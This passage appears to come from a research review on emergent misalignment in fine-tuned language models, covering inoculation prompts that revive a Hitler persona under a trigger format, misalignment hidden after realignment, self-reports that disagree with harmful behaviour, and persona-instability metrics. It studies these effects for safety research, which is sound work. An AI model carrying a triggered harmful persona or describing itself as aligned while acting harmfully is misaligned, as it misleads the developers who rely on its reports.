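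A second experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, all written in a distinctive format. Models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona rarely or never appeared without a system prompt. When the researchers restored the instruction, those nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time, more often than the models trained without it ever had. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

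The effect on general misalignment was much smaller. The rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler persona in every run, and only prompts very close to the original revived it. The range of prompts that trigger the persona evidently depends heavily on how the inoculation prompt is worded.

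A third experiment trained the model on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt instructed the model to answer trivia wrongly but otherwise behave in its ordinary, helpful way, so nothing in it called for malicious answers to the standard questions.

| Model | Source of the wrong answers | Misalignment rate with inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
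| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training a model on its own answers helped GPT-4.1 and, in a further test, DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Written reasoning may help because it includes an explicit innocent explanation, for example that the user wants a wrong answer.

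These details matter because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where the model reasons before answering and learns from its own answers. Both conditions should make conditional misalignment less likely. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the 75–90% figure doesn't measure how much misalignment the prompt would have triggered.

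Editing weights to remove a disposition has a similar problem. Nadaf's edits had already failed, and a prompt resembling an inoculation prompt made misaligned answers noticeably more probable in one of the edited models.

### Whether behaviour and self-description agree

If a misaligned disposition is a stable part of a model's character, it should show in how the model describes itself as well as in what it does. Vaugrante and colleagues found that, across 15 versions of GPT-4.1, those that rated themselves as more misaligned also tended to give more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

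The models' self-reports matched their behavior less well after realignment. Models retrained on correct trivia scored 9% of the maximum for choosing harmful intentions, down from 92%, and rated their own misalignment at 0.14 out of 1, down from 0.62. Their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. Retraining changed what these models wrote about themselves more than it changed their worst answers, so a developer shouldn't rely on asking a model whether retraining has worked.

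Weckauff and colleagues use "coherent-persona" for the models that identified with the misaligned AI (medical, financial and sports) and "inverted-persona" for those that identified with the aligned AI (code, legal and security). When each question was scored by the worst of ten answers, the coherent-persona models were harmful on 87–93% of questions, and the inverted-persona models on 97% (security), 92% (legal) and 65% (code), so the difference doesn't come from how badly the models behave.

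The coherent models also identified their harmful answers as their own 88–99% of the time, but did no better than chance with their harmless ones. The split was similar but less sharp in Llama 3.1 70B, where the three advice models chose the misaligned description 76–95% of the time and the other three chose the aligned one 86–99% of the time.

To look for an explanation, Weckauff and colleagues computed two directions in each model's activations. One separates harmful from harmless answers, and the other separates self-reports of misalignment from self-reports of alignment. The two were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that training could change one without the other.

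However, the directions were nearly perpendicular in the coherent models too, so this can't explain why only three models were inverted. One direction also came from full answers and the other mostly from labels and ratings, and that difference alone might make them perpendicular. The behavioural result is more convincing, and suggests that fine-tuning can firmly establish a harmful habit without making the model describe itself as harmful.

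### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente question whether there is a stable character, and call the loss of distinct characters persona-model collapse. Besides counting extreme ratings, they computed two measures from their moral questionnaire, which has 30 scored questions rated from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times in each of 100 roles. Let μ(p, q) and σ(p, q) be the mean and standard deviation of the ten ratings for role p on question q.

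S = mean over q of [standard deviation over p of μ(p, q)]

R = 1 / [mean over p and q of σ(p, q)]

Susceptibility (S) is high when a model's answers differ greatly between roles. Robustness (R) is high when the model gives the same answer each time it plays the same role.

Across GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, training on insecure code raised S by 70% on average and lowered R by 75%. Training on secure code lowered R by 60%. In the earlier ICML version, which used DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of Qwen3.5, Costa and Vicente reported a 55% rise in S and a 65% fall in R. They later excluded DeepSeek because both kinds of training left it barely coherent.

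The word "collapse" fits poorly with the rise in S, which means that the average answers of different roles moved further apart. For example, if two characters rate a statement 2 and 3 before training and 0 and 5 afterwards, the standard deviation of their ratings rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and they become easier to tell apart. Costa and Vicente interpret the change as a loss of nuance, with characters reduced to all-or-nothing answers. That fits the rise in extreme ratings, but it is different from characters blending together.

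R is easier to interpret, and the control matters most for this measure. A 75% fall in R means that the typical variation between repetitions quadrupled, and a 60% fall means that it rose to two and a half times its original level. The kind of instability also differed. In GPT-4o, repeated ratings of the same item in the same role spanned at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, compared with two cases after training on secure code and none in the original model.

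The pattern also appears outside moral questions. On a personality questionnaire, training GPT-4o on insecure code raised S by 88% and lowered R by 77%, while training it on secure code raised S by 1% and lowered R by 57%. A loss of general ability doesn't seem to be the cause, since none of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test. But in two Qwen models trained on medical, financial and sports data with gentler settings, S rose by only 4–16%, and several of those increases were small compared with the uncertainty.

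Another comparison is evidence against the idea that the insecure-code models simply adopt a villain persona. When Costa and Vicente had the original models play eight cruel or fanatical characters, the models gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, rated nearly every moral value highly, including those two. The usual assistant doesn't answer like that either, though a general shift towards high ratings might produce the same pattern.

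If the model's characters have become less stable, a high misalignment rate might mean that the model no longer keeps reliably to its good character, rather than that it has settled into a bad one. Costa and Vicente did not retrain their models on benign data, so we don't know whether R recovers as quickly as the misalignment rate did in GPT-4o.

### What happens to trait directions during realignment

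Wang and colleagues are the only ones in this group known to have tracked persona features while a misaligned model recovered, and they used sparse autoencoder latents, not persona vectors. Dubiński and colleagues, Vaugrante and colleagues, and Costa and Vicente did not track any trait direction during realignment. Weckauff and colleagues computed directions only in models that were still misaligned, and Rao and colleagues tracked the adapter's weights through realignment, not a trait direction.

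To test whether training a misaligned model on benign data removes the disposition or only confines it to certain contexts, one could save checkpoints during that training and project the model's activations onto a persona vector, using both neutral prompts and prompts with the coding cue. The neutral projection should return to the original model's value in either case, so neutral prompts alone couldn't distinguish the two outcomes. The cued projection should also return if the disposition is removed, but stay high if it is only confined.

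The baseline would have to be the model from before the bad training, since Nghiem and colleagues' monitor failed when its baseline was already misaligned. Steering the model at each checkpoint would also be useful. If a realigned model needs much weaker steering than the original model to become misaligned, it has kept some effect of the bad training that the standard questions don't detect.
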